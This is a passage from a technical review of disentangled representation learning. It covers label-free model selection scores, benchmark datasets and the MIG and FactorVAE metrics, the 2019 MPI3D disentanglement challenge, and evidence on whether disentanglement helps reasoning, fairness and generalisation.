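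The most direct reply came from a DeepMind group that included several of the inventors of β-VAE. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking models without labels by comparing them with one another. They started from Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of why VAEs favour particular coordinates. If that explanation is right, training runs that disentangle a dataset should all arrive at the same coordinates, apart from order and sign, while entangled runs can each end at a different mixture.

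Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains models from several seeds at each setting and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it measures the similarity between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. Each informative coordinate is scored by squaring its strongest similarity and dividing by the sum of all its similarities. A coordinate whose only nonzero similarity is 0.9 scores 0.9, while one with two similarities of 0.6 and no others scores 0.36/1.2 = 0.3. UDR averages these scores over the coordinates in both models, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs.

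Duan and colleagues evaluated UDR on 5,400 models, including models that Locatello and colleagues had trained and released. UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based metrics, or 0.60 when the rankings covered models from all settings instead of one. The label-based metrics had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. UDR's result is good for a method that uses no labels, but less good for choosing a single encoder. If the scores are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.60 means the better of two random models ranks first about 71% of the time.

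A more basic weakness of UDR is also that runs can agree without having found all the factors. Duan and colleagues themselves noted that it does not penalise models that learn only some of them, and that such models often score higher. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, encountered this problem when they used UDR to guide training. One group of models reached a UDR score of 0.899 with a MIG of only 0.198, because the models had consistently learned the few factors that change the most pixels and ignored the rest. They responded by removing the variation due to those factors from the data, training again to find the next ones, and using all the factors found so far as labels for a final model. On dSprites and Shapes3D this gave higher average scores than earlier unsupervised methods, with comparatively little variance, but it required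 training many populations of models.

Runs can also agree on unwanted coordinates, such as position plus size and position minus size, and that agreement raises their UDR score. Duan and colleagues accept this because they argue that a dataset may have several equally valid sets of factors, just as hue and saturation or red, green and blue can both describe a colour. They fault label-based metrics for allowing only one set. Allen's result raised the same dispute over what counts as a factor.

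Later label-free scores had mixed results. *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019) introduced another agreement score, ModelCentrality, which did better than UDR on dSprites and a dataset of rendered teapots. *DAVA* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2023) reported tests on three datasets and found that ModelCentrality did poorly on one of them, a more varied version of dSprites. On another, MPI3D-toy, which shows a simulated robot arm, UDR's correlation with the label-based metrics changed sign, so choosing by UDR there would tend to select worse models.

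Estermann and Wattenhofer proposed a score that needs only one model. To compute it, they shuffle each latent variable separately across images, decode the shuffled codes, and train a classifier to tell the results from ordinary reconstructions. A model gets the maximum score if the classifier does no better than guessing. The score correlated positively with the label-based metrics on all three datasets, but they note that passing this test is necessary for disentanglement, not sufficient. The rotated code from the theorem would also get the maximum score, because its coordinates are independent and shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

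Measures of agreement between models can be misleading. *From Core to Detail* (2026), which studies invertible networks that order their latent variables by information content, compares models trained from different seeds by how their latent variables change the image. As a check, the researchers scrambled the coordinates of two models with random rotations. A simple similarity measure still counted 527 latent variables as stable across the pair because it was picking up the uneven variance of the data. The researchers replaced it with a measure that corrects for this.

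In 2020, Locatello and colleagues mentioned UDR as a possible way to choose stable settings, but still called unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also described the problem as open and offered another score.

### Whether newer methods depend less on the seed

Another approach is to make every run good, so that the choice between runs matters less. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) make the clearest recent attempt with SteeringDRL, in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which replaces the VAE's decoder with a network that learns to remove noise from images, guided by the code. They first trained a small version on Shapes3D with 25 seeds. All the runs ended with similar reconstruction quality but very different disentanglement,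 and they split into two groups early in training. In one group, reconstruction nearly reached its best while disentanglement lagged far behind. In the other, both improved gradually.

Rasal and colleagues suspected that the first group of runs was using connections that let image detail bypass the code, and that the amount of noise in the early training images affected which path a run took. They added gates to those connections that start almost closed, began training with lightly noised images before widening the range, and changed how the loss weights different noise levels. With all three changes, over ten seeds on Shapes3D, the standard deviation, averaged over three metrics, fell from 0.093 to 0.039, and the average score rose from 0.656 to 0.757. The new loss weighting alone raised the average score slightly more, to 0.767, but only reduced the standard deviation to 0.078, so the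 other two changes mainly made the results more consistent across seeds.

The earlier arithmetic also applies to these gains, because each method has ten seeds and published standard deviations. On Shapes3D the DCI score rose from 0.828 to 0.926, or about 2.9 standard errors. On Cars3D, the dataset of rendered cars, it rose from 0.208 to 0.527, or more than 8 standard errors. On MPI3D-toy it fell from 0.627 to 0.602, or 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. So SteeringDRL brought a real improvement on two of the three datasets. DCI scores became more stable on Shapes3D and MPI3D-toy but less stable on Cars3D, where their spread rose from 0.035 to 0.112, an increase even as a proportion of the average score.

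Some other recent methods have even smaller reported spreads. Rasal and colleagues list DCI standard deviations for DyGA of 0.001 on Shapes3D and 0.013 on Cars3D, though they took these figures from the literature and did not rerun the method under matched conditions. Seed sensitivity can therefore apparently be reduced, at least on the standard datasets, and the 2019 percentages should not be applied to diffusion models. Selection without labels has advanced less. Rasal and colleagues kept the same training schedule for all three datasets, but they warn that new settings may need tuning and suggest that a robust unsupervised score could help.

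## Checking the benchmarks: toy images, disagreeing scores and the 2019 competition

Almost all the scores in the previous sections come from a few collections of small images whose factors the researchers knew in advance. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) call dSprites the most commonly used dataset for measuring disentanglement and describe several related datasets.

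| Dataset | What the pictures show | Factors | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat hearts, ovals and squares | Shape, size, rotation, horizontal and vertical position | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | A rendered solid object in a room | Colour of floor, wall and object; size, shape, orientation | 480,000 |
| Cars3D | Rendered car models | Car model and two viewing angles | 17,568 |
| SmallNORB | Photographs of 50 toys | Toy category, individual toy, lighting, two viewing angles | 48,600 |

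Each of these datasets comes with a complete list of its factors, and every combination of their values appears equally often, so the factors are independent. A method that pushes its coordinates towards independence therefore relies on a property that the designers built in. In ordinary photographs, the factors may not be independent, and nobody has a complete list of them. Even on dSprites, the list is partly a matter of choice. When Chen and colleagues scored their models on that dataset, they treated shape as noise and counted only the other four factors.

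Disentanglement research aimed to discover unknown factors, but it came to rely on datasets with known factors because it needed a way to measure success. The usual alternative was to vary one coordinate at a time and look at the decoded images. Kim and Mnih considered this too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms, since someone would have to inspect many sequences across images, seeds and stages of training. They conceded that it was the only option for data without known factors, but hoped that a reliable score based on labels could at least be used to check future scores that didn't need them. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2020) later proposed a score that needs no labels. The evidence for it was that it correlated well with label-based scores, which can be checked only on datasets with known factors.

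Cost also mattered. Gondal and colleagues explain that real recordings are expensive and that their true factors are often unavailable. Researchers could judge results on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, only by eye.

### Two metrics, step by step

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to replace the one on which β-VAE had reached 99.2%. To compute the older score, the experimenter holds one factor fixed, varies the rest, and trains a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the differences between codes. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% even though it encoded only position and size and ignored rotation. The classifier could identify the trials where rotation was fixed by elimination, because all the informative coordinates varied in those trials.

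Their replacement works as follows:

1. Choose a factor, such as size, and draw a batch of images that all have the same size but differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode the images, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Record which coordinate varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat this for many batches, and assign each coordinate to the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate varied least. The score is the share of batches in which this assignment gives the right factor.

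The Mutual Information Gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, involves no classifier. For each factor vₖ, one measures how much information every coordinate carries about it and takes the difference between the best coordinate, z₍₁₎, and the second best, z₍₂₎. Dividing by the factor's entropy H(vₖ), the information needed to specify its value, puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average over all K factors:

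(1/K) · Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

Four equally likely pictures can show how the two scores behave. Suppose an object is on the left (p = 0) or the right (p = 1), and is small (s = 0) or large (s = 1), so each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. If the two coordinates are p and s, each carries 1 bit about its own factor and nothing about the other, so the MIG is 1. Fixing p stops the first coordinate from varying, and fixing s stops the second, so the FactorVAE score is also 1.

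Now suppose the coordinates are p + s and p − s. The sum is 0 or 2 for half of the pictures, which reveals p, and 1 for the other half, which does not determine p. The sum therefore carries half a bit of information about p. The difference carries the same amount, and each coordinate also carries half a bit about s. The gap between the two coordinates' information is zero for both factors, so the MIG is zero. When p is fixed, the two coordinates vary equally, so the FactorVAE score is 0.5, no better than guessing.

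The scores agree on these two codes, but not on some others:

| Coordinates of the code | MIG | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| p; s | 1 | 1 |
| p; p again; s | 0.5 | 1 |
| p + ½s; s − ½p | 0 | 1 |
| p + 2s; pure noise | 1 | 0.5 |
| p + s; p − s | 0 | 0.5 |

The MIG gives a lower score to a code that stores position twice, as Chen and colleagues intended, because they saw no need for a second coordinate. But a second coordinate is reasonable for some factors. A single number cannot represent a full rotation without a jump, and the successful β-VAE on dSprites used two coordinates for rotation. The MIG also gives the maximum score to the single coordinate p + 2s, which takes a different value for each of the four pictures. This coordinate encodes both factors, but no other coordinate carries information about either, so the gaps are as large as possible.

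The FactorVAE score has the opposite weakness, because it depends on which coordinate varies least and not on whether that coordinate stays still. In the third row, fixing p leaves the first coordinate with a fifth of its usual variance and the second with four fifths, so the score is perfect even though both coordinates mix the factors. The score stays at 1 for any mixing weight below 1 and drops to 0.5 at exactly 1. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, calls this kind of step function the worst case, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in quality. The MIG of zero in the third row is too harsh, though, because with four pictures and no noise, any value of either coordinate identifies the picture completely. That would not happen with a noisy encoder and many images.

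### Where the scores agree

On trained models, the scores tend to agree in pairs. Locatello reports in his thesis that the FactorVAE score and the older β-VAE score ranked models similarly, and that MIG and DCI also agreed with each other. He warns that correlated scores may still measure different properties, and that the correlation can depend on how one estimates the link between factors and coordinates. Gondal and colleagues found at least a mild correlation between all their metrics except Modularity, which is meant to measure whether each coordinate depends on a single factor. Together with the average correlation of 0.67 that Duan and colleagues reported, these results suggest that the metrics can separate very bad models from good ones but are much less reliable for ranking the good ones.

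*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) examined whether metrics give a high score to every code that is disentangled by definition and a low score to every code that is entangled, and concluded that most do not. It attributed much of the disagreement between metrics to differences in the properties they were designed to capture. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) derived new metrics from explicit logical definitions, one set for modularity and one for informativeness (whether the code retains the factors). The disentanglement part of DCI agreed weakly with the modularity metrics, while its informativeness part disagreed weakly with the informativeness metrics.

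The disagreement grows when codes have many coordinates. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) compared VAE-type models with BYOL, a method that learns much larger codes by matching different views of the same image. The models' ranking often changed from one metric to the next, and BYOL's position changed most. The study concludes that comparing codes of different sizes requires a new metric.

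### A million photographs of a robot arm

Gondal's group, four of whom had also worked on the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, wanted to know whether any of this carried over to real images. They built a closed, evenly lit box in which a robotic arm held up 3D-printed objects in front of cameras. Their dataset, MPI3D, has seven factors: 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours, and 40 positions for each of two joints in the arm. It contains a photograph of every combination, 1,036,800 in all. The objects have rotational symmetries, but the group arranged the arm so that the symmetry axes never line up with the joints, so the joint angles can always be worked out from the picture.

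MPI3D also includes two simulated versions with the same factors. MPI3D-toy is deliberately crude, while MPI3D-realistic is hard to tell from the photographs by eye.

For a first test, they trained 270 models, using six methods at five strengths with three seeds on each version of the images. Encoders trained on simulations did poorly on photographs. Models trained on the crude simulations could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic simulations nearly always got the background, camera height and arm position right, but often got the object wrong. Objects take up few pixels, so mistakes about them add little to the reconstruction error.

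Simulation was more useful for choosing a method and its settings. A model with the settings that scored best on the realistic images beat a randomly chosen model on the photographs 72% of the time, compared with 78% for settings chosen on the crude images. With three seeds per setting, that difference could be chance. In the 2019 study, settings carried over to a different dataset had given only a small advantage. The advantage was probably larger here because all three versions show the same scene with the same factors.

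Later work confirmed that encoders are hard to move between simulated images and photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that its method, DEAR, had a FactorVAE score of about 0.95 when trained and tested on the same version of MPI3D, whether simulated or photographed. An encoder trained on the simulated images scored 0.49 on the photographs, and one trained on the photographs scored 0.56 on the simulated images.

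MPI3D replaced rendered images with photographs but kept the complete grid of known, independent factors. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2019), one reviewer predicted that the dataset would become a de facto standard. Another thought it differed from older datasets mainly in the difficulty of its images, and would have preferred a set of real tasks where disentangled codes could prove useful.

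### The 2019 competition

The NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge was based on MPI3D. Its organisers, who included Locatello, Bachem and Bengio, came from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ETH Zurich, Mila and Google Brain. According to the official page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge* (2019), nobody knew how well the best methods worked on real data, and possible uses in medicine and fair decision-making made it "high time to bring disentanglement to the real-world".

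The competition had two stages, from June to August and from September to October 2019. Participants submitted code, which the organisers' server used to train a model, from scratch or from pre-trained weights, on unlabelled images in random order. In stage 1 participants developed their methods on MPI3D-toy. The public leaderboard used MPI3D-realistic, and the final ranking used the real photographs, which stayed hidden until the end. So it was mainly the learning method and its settings that had to transfer from simulation to reality. In stage 2 both leaderboards used photographs, as AIcrowd announced at the start, and the final ranking used objects that participants had not seen.

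These rules addressed several of the criticisms in the 2019 study. Hidden test data prevented participants from tuning a method to the final images, and retraining on the server prevented them from submitting a single encoder that had scored well by chance. The organisers reserved the right to disqualify methods that would fail on a slightly different mechanical set-up. Participants had to submit a three-page report, and prizewinners had to release their code.

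The prizes totalled 20,000 euros, with 11,000 for the top three places in the two stages and 9,000 for the best reports. The organisers ranked the entries separately on five metrics: the FactorVAE score, MIG, DCI, SAP and IRS. They then added up each entry's five ranks, and the lowest total won. SAP compares how well the two best coordinates predict each factor. IRS is high when a coordinate that tracks one factor stays steady while other factors change.

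DMIRLAB, a group at Guangdong University of Technology, won both stages, with Maximilian Seitzer second and Amir Abdi third each time, according to the results posted in the forum thread *Thanking the organizers*. The organisers gave no awards for reports because they received too few and the quality was too low.

### How the winners did it

The winners used FactorVAE, a method from the previous year. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Disentanglement Challenge* that they chose not to design another penalty, because results depended so heavily on randomness and settings. They enlarged the network, gave it 256 latent variables in stage 1 and trained it for longer. Between 30,000 and 1,000,000 training steps, MIG rose from 0.06 to 0.39 and DCI from 0.14 to 0.52, but the FactorVAE score only from 0.45 to 0.48.

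Locatello and colleagues had held the architecture and the length of training fixed, so this was new evidence that both can matter as much as the penalty. Qiao and colleagues explain it by saying that better reconstruction brings better alignment with the factors. This is less convincing, because by the 2019 theorem a model with rotated coordinates can reconstruct the images just as well. Their evidence is also weak, since they report one number per setting and the table from which they picked FactorVAE seems to contain errors. It lists identical results for β-VAE and AnnealedVAE on all five metrics, and it gives β-TCVAE a nearly perfect MIG of 0.981 but a DCI of 0.093.

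In stage 2 they varied the number of latent variables, and the larger models scored better on some metrics and much worse on others. Going from 256 to 3,072 raised the FactorVAE score from 0.45 to 0.54 and DCI from 0.58 to 0.67, but lowered MIG from 0.42 to 0.01 and SAP from 0.17 to 0.01. One would expect this if the larger codes stored the same factor in several coordinates, like the second code in the example above.

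The runner-up, Seitzer, used data from outside the competition's dataset. In stage 1, as *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge* (Seitzer, 2020) describes, he passed each image through a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. He condensed the output to 512 numbers and trained a β-VAE on these instead of on pixels. AIcrowd had announced that participants could pre-train their models on any data.

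For stage 2, Seitzer, Foltyn and Kemeth (2020), in a report with the same main title, went further and used the labels of the two simulated datasets to train the feature extractor to predict all seven factors. It reached about 98% accuracy for the joints and 99.9% for the rest. Only the β-VAE that followed was unsupervised. The table shows their best results on photographs.

| Metric | Stage 1: ImageNet features | Stage 2: factor labels from simulation | Stage 2: unfamiliar objects |
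|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 0.792 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| DCI | 0.527 | 0.809 | 0.589 |
| SAP | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.192 |
| MIG | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.268 |
| IRS | 0.623 | 0.547 | 0.447 |

The first two columns are for the same photographs. With the labels, the FactorVAE score became almost perfect, but the MIG hardly changed. The features contained nearly all the information about the factors, so the remaining problem was probably how the β-VAE distributed the factors over its 16 coordinates. However, the β-VAE's own network also changed between the stages, which confounds the comparison. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledged that their approach needs task-specific labels, which restricts its use, although it did show that supervision in simulation can improve results on real images.

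### What the ranking measured

In stage 1, Seitzer ranked first of 35 on the FactorVAE score, second on DCI and SAP, third on MIG, and 21st on IRS. His five ranks added up to 29, with IRS contributing 21 of that total. On the final data of stage 2, Seitzer and colleagues ranked first of 11 on the FactorVAE score and on SAP, and last on IRS.

A low rank on IRS was weak evidence of a bad model. Seitzer noticed that IRS tended to rise with the pressure on the latent variables and could stay high when training collapsed and the code carried almost no information. The organisers' unmodified example code had an IRS of 0.62 on MPI3D-realistic, slightly above Seitzer's 0.60, but disentangled poorly by the other measures. AIcrowd also lists a submission with an IRS of 0.805 and a MIG of 0.008. Summing ranks makes this problem worse, because every collapsed model that beats a good one on IRS pushes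 the good one down a place.

The winner depended on the ranking rule. Mohanty, in *[Announcement] Leaderboard Computation*, told participants that the leaderboard had until then been sorted by the FactorVAE score alone. Ranking the same final submissions that way would have put Seitzer first in both stages. Participants also debated adding up the raw scores, but one objected that metrics with large values would dominate the total. Another suggested dividing each score by the best value anyone had achieved before adding.

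The third-placed team used that kind of total in its own experiments. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, trained six methods on MPI3D-toy, and β-TCVAE came first with 4.71 out of a possible 5. Leaving IRS out of the sum would drop it to fifth. From the decoded images, they judged that none of the models had truly disentangled the factors. DIP-VAE-II, which came last on the total, looked more promising than several higher-scoring methods and used more of its latent variables. They concluded that the five metrics were inadequate. Their search for good settings was limited, as they acknowledge, and judging by eye is subjective, but the effect of removing IRS is enough to show that the ranking was fragile.

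Using five metrics was still a reasonable decision. Each has known weaknesses, and a participant who exploits a weakness in one will usually score worse on another. But the total has no clear meaning when the metrics reward different properties. The server also used labels to pick each participant's best submission, which avoided the problem of choosing a model without labels. The ranking therefore measured how well each participant's best submission recovered seven chosen factors of one robot arm, averaged over the five metrics, and did not test whether a method could find factors that nobody had listed.

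### Realistic data in 2025

Researchers kept using the same datasets. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested their method on dSprites and Shapes3D in *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement*, and in 2026 Rasal and colleagues used Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D-toy. In October 2025 the computer vision conference ICCV hosted DRL4Real, a workshop that aimed to move the field to realistic applications. In its announcement, *The 1st International Workshop and Challenge on Disentangled Representation Learning*, Jin, Chen and colleagues wrote that such research "remains confined to synthetic scenarios" and attributed this to a lack of realistic benchmarks and unified metrics. Workshop organisers have an interest in describing a gap that their workshop will fill, but this diagnosis closely matches the one that the organisers of the 2019 competition gave six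 years earlier.

The workshop accepted nine papers, which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)*. Several use realistic data, but they mostly specify in advance what the model should separate. A system for generating driving scenes derives its codes for scene content, weather and speed from labels. A video model derives its code for what stays constant from the first frame, and its codes for motion from the differences between that frame and later ones. Another method uses the match between images and text descriptions to guide the separation. The papers also use different measures of success, with scores for image quality, the accuracy of object placement or the detection of anomalies, so they do not provide the unified metric the organisers wanted.

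## Checking the benefits: whether disentanglement helped on other tasks

For several years, few people checked whether disentangled representations helped on downstream tasks as promised. According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review of a paper on visual reasoning, their usefulness had "mostly been taken for granted".

### Learning from fewer labels

Locatello and colleagues ran the simplest test in their 2019 study. They trained classifiers to read the true factors back from each model's code, using logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They then divided the average accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the average accuracy with 10,000. This ratio did not reliably rise with disentanglement. It should have risen if disentangled codes were easier to learn from, because a classifier would then get closer to its final accuracy with only 100 examples.

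The ratio is a crude measure because a nearly useless code can score higher than a good one. In an invented example, a code that gives 72% accuracy with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.8, while a code that gives 30% both times has a ratio of 1. The result may also depend on the classifier. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of the coordinates, and any weighted sum of position and size can also be written as a weighted sum of position plus size and position minus size, so separating the two should help it little. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it should benefit from separation. The paper's efficiency plot for dSprites uses trees, which makes the null result harder to dismiss.

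A null result like this could have at least three explanations: the codes were not disentangled enough, the task did not need disentanglement, or disentanglement does not help. The 2019 test doesn't show which is right. Locatello and colleagues warned that their models had not reliably produced disentangled codes, and that models trained with some supervision might produce a different result. The task may also not have needed disentanglement, since reading off one factor at a time is about the easiest task one could set.

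*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) reported a more encouraging result on a harder task. The task used puzzles like those in Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses among six answers. Between one and three factors stay constant within each row. For example, the objects in the first row might all be red and those in the second all blue. The solver has to work out which factors stay constant and pick the picture that fits. The wrong answers are similar enough to the right one that matching superficial features doesn't help much.

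The researchers trained 360 encoders, using six methods at six strengths, with five seeds for each setting, on modified versions of both dSprites and Shapes3D. They then trained ten reasoning networks on the output of each encoder, for a total of 3,600. Over the first 20,000 training steps, the reasoning networks tended to be more accurate when their encoder scored higher on FactorVAE or the older β-VAE metric. The relation was weak for MIG and SAP. By 100,000 steps, none of the disentanglement scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted it better.

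This is evidence of faster learning, but with a lot of data. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the "few-sample" period extends to 640,000 puzzles. The result is little help in judging whether disentanglement would benefit someone with 100 labelled images.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with Ada-GVAE, a VAE that learns from pairs of images differing in only some of their factors. The benefit again appeared only at small sample sizes, where encoders with a lower reconstruction loss did much better on the puzzles. This is consistent with disentanglement helping, but it would also happen if those encoders had just kept more information about the images.

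### Separation or information

Most disentanglement scores depend partly on whether a code contains the factors at all. If an encoder has lost an object's size, none of the code's coordinates can track size, which lowers the score. A reasoning network that uses this code will also fail on puzzles about size. Scores and reasoning accuracy would therefore rise together across many models even if the way the information was arranged made no difference.

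Locatello and colleagues had raised this problem in 2019. On the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D, most of their disentanglement scores correlated with classifier accuracy, but they could not tell whether this was because the codes separated the factors or because they held more information about them. Van Steenkiste's group argued that their own encoders mostly reconstructed the images well, so any differences should come from how the codes stored information. But a reconstruction can look good and still get a factor wrong if that factor affects few pixels.

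Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, tried to settle the question using the same puzzles. They trained 360 VAEs with disentangling penalties and 360 encoders with BYOL, which has no such penalty. On each encoder's codes, they trained five reasoning networks of the original type and five transformers, 7,200 networks in total. They measured informativeness by how accurately a linear model could predict the factors from each code. The table compares the best encoder of each kind. MED is a disentanglement score suited to comparing codes of different sizes.

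| Puzzles and reasoning network | Best VAE: accuracy | Best VAE: MED | Best BYOL: accuracy | Best BYOL: MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, original network | 84.8% | 0.60 | 87.1% | 0.13 |
| Shapes3D, transformer | 87.0% | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.12 |
| dSprites, original network | 68.7% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.13 |
| dSprites, transformer | 66.4% | 0.29 | 78.1% | 0.13 |

The BYOL codes were much less disentangled but did at least as well. Some of the gaps are small compared with the spread between reasoning networks, which reached 7 percentage points, so the table is better evidence that the BYOL codes did equally well than that they did better. BYOL also differs from a VAE in ways other than disentanglement, such as the size of its code.

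The comparison among the VAEs avoids that problem. On Shapes3D with the original reasoning network, the linear classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91 with reasoning accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 0.62 for the FactorVAE score, 0.19 for DCI and 0.04 for MIG. The FactorVAE score also had a correlation of 0.65 with the classifier's accuracy, while MIG's was only 0.06. The disentanglement scores that best predicted reasoning accuracy were therefore the ones that also correlated with how much information the classifier could extract.

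Nai and colleagues then compared each VAE with the five others whose classifier accuracy was closest to its own. After 1,000 steps, or 32,000 puzzles, the more disentangled codes still had a small advantage, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.28 depending on the score. By 5,000 steps, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.10. Disentanglement may therefore help early learning, but much less than the unadjusted results suggested.

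This is strong evidence that a code doesn't need one factor per coordinate, because it comes from the task on which disentanglement had looked most useful, a task that requires information about the factors. It doesn't show that the form of a code is irrelevant. A linear classifier counts only information that it can easily extract, and Higgins and colleagues had promised that kind of readability when they called a code interpretable. If separating the factors makes them easier to read, adjusting for readability removes part of the benefit of separation.

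The best VAEs were still far from perfectly disentangled, so greater disentanglement might bring a stronger benefit. Van Steenkiste's group found that reasoning networks learned quickly from the true factors, but this may be because the true factors contain all the relevant information, not only because they are perfectly separated. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of the network on the true factors and another on a known rotation of them, which mixes the factors without losing information.

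Disentanglement may also help only when the predictor is designed to exploit it. In *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Bertrand reports evidence that disentangled codes improve generalisation when they are combined with sparse predictors, which use only a few coordinates. Such a predictor needs one coordinate to predict an object's position from a disentangled code. If the code thoroughly mixes ten factors across ten coordinates, the predictor needs all ten coordinates, so favouring a few no longer helps.

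### Fairness

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, studied a setting in which nobody records the sensitive attribute, perhaps for privacy reasons. They reused the 12,600 models from the earlier study and trained more than 90,000 predictors on the models' codes. For each predictor, one factor was the target and another served as the sensitive attribute. The predictor learned from 10,000 examples labelled only with the target.

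They called a predictor fair if its predictions had the same distribution for every value of the sensitive attribute, a condition known as demographic parity. Their measure of unfairness was

(1/|S|) · Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)),

where ŷ is the prediction, S is the set of sensitive values and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a predictor labels half of all objects as large, but 60% of the red ones and 40% of the blue ones. Each colour then differs from the overall distribution by 0.1, so the unfairness is 0.1.

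The target and the sensitive attribute were independent in these datasets, yet the predictions could still be unfair. For example, suppose both are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the image reveals only their sum. When the sum is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor that matches these probabilities will answer 1 in 25% of cases when the sensitive attribute is 0, and in 75% when it is 1. No encoder could fix this, because the image lacks the necessary information. Disentanglement might help in milder cases, where the image contains both factors but the predictor fails to separate them.

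Unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven datasets. Every disentanglement score except Modularity was consistently correlated with lower unfairness, DCI most strongly. But fairer predictors also tended to be more accurate, so the researchers compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy, an adjustment that Nai and colleagues later adopted. This weakened the correlations. They disappeared for some scores on Shapes3D and for most on SmallNORB, but some association remained on the other datasets.

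There is modest evidence that disentanglement helps with fairness beyond its connection to accuracy. Nai and colleagues repeated the fairness test and again found that informativeness predicted fairness best. Simply choosing the most accurate predictor from a group also gives much of the benefit. In the fairness study, that predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This method requires labels for the target but no disentanglement score, although the researchers warn that it will not always work.

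The study's "sensitive attributes" were properties such as an object's colour or size. In real disputes about fairness, the sensitive attribute is often correlated with the target, a case the study left for later work. Correlation also makes it harder to learn a separated code. Tonnaer's *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations* cites 2021 experiments by Träuble and colleagues in which encoders trained on correlated factors learned codes that reflected the correlations.

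One possible reason is that VAEs tend to follow the directions of greatest variance. Suppose position and size each have variance 1, have a correlation of 0.7, and change the pixels by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. The variance is then greatest (1.7) along the direction in which position and size increase together, and least (0.3) along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases by the same amount. A VAE that follows these directions will mix position and size in both coordinates, so a predictor of position would have to use two coordinates that both also depend on size.

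### New combinations of familiar factors

The hope that disentangled models could handle unseen combinations goes back at least to *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), and *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) seemed to confirm it. Its VAE was trained on images with no objects in one block of horizontal and vertical positions, but still encoded objects there almost perfectly.

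The result depends on how much is missing, as Montero, Ludwig and colleagues found in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites with three kinds of gap:

- one small block of combinations, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner
- all squares in the right half of the image, although squares still appeared on the left and other shapes on the right
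- every object in the right half of the image

The models could reconstruct images from the small missing block whether or not they were disentangled. None could draw the missing squares on the right, or objects in a half of the image that had always been empty in training. Tests on Shapes3D gave the same pattern. But disentanglement changed the type of error. Given a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there.

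These VAEs were not perfectly disentangled, even though the researchers chose the most disentangled of three runs. The researchers therefore removed the encoder and gave the true factor values directly to a decoder. This decoder had a better average reconstruction score but also failed to draw the missing combinations. Poor disentanglement cannot explain this failure, since the decoder's input was perfectly disentangled.

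Training a network to reconstruct images might not be enough to make it learn how factors combine. To test this, the researchers showed the network two images and an instruction such as "shape", and trained it to redraw the first image with the second one's shape. The codes became highly disentangled, but the network still failed when larger sets of images were left out of training. When training included no squares on the right, the reconstruction loss was 50 on the training images and 346 on the excluded ones. When it included no shapes at all on the right, the losses were 32 and 19,139.

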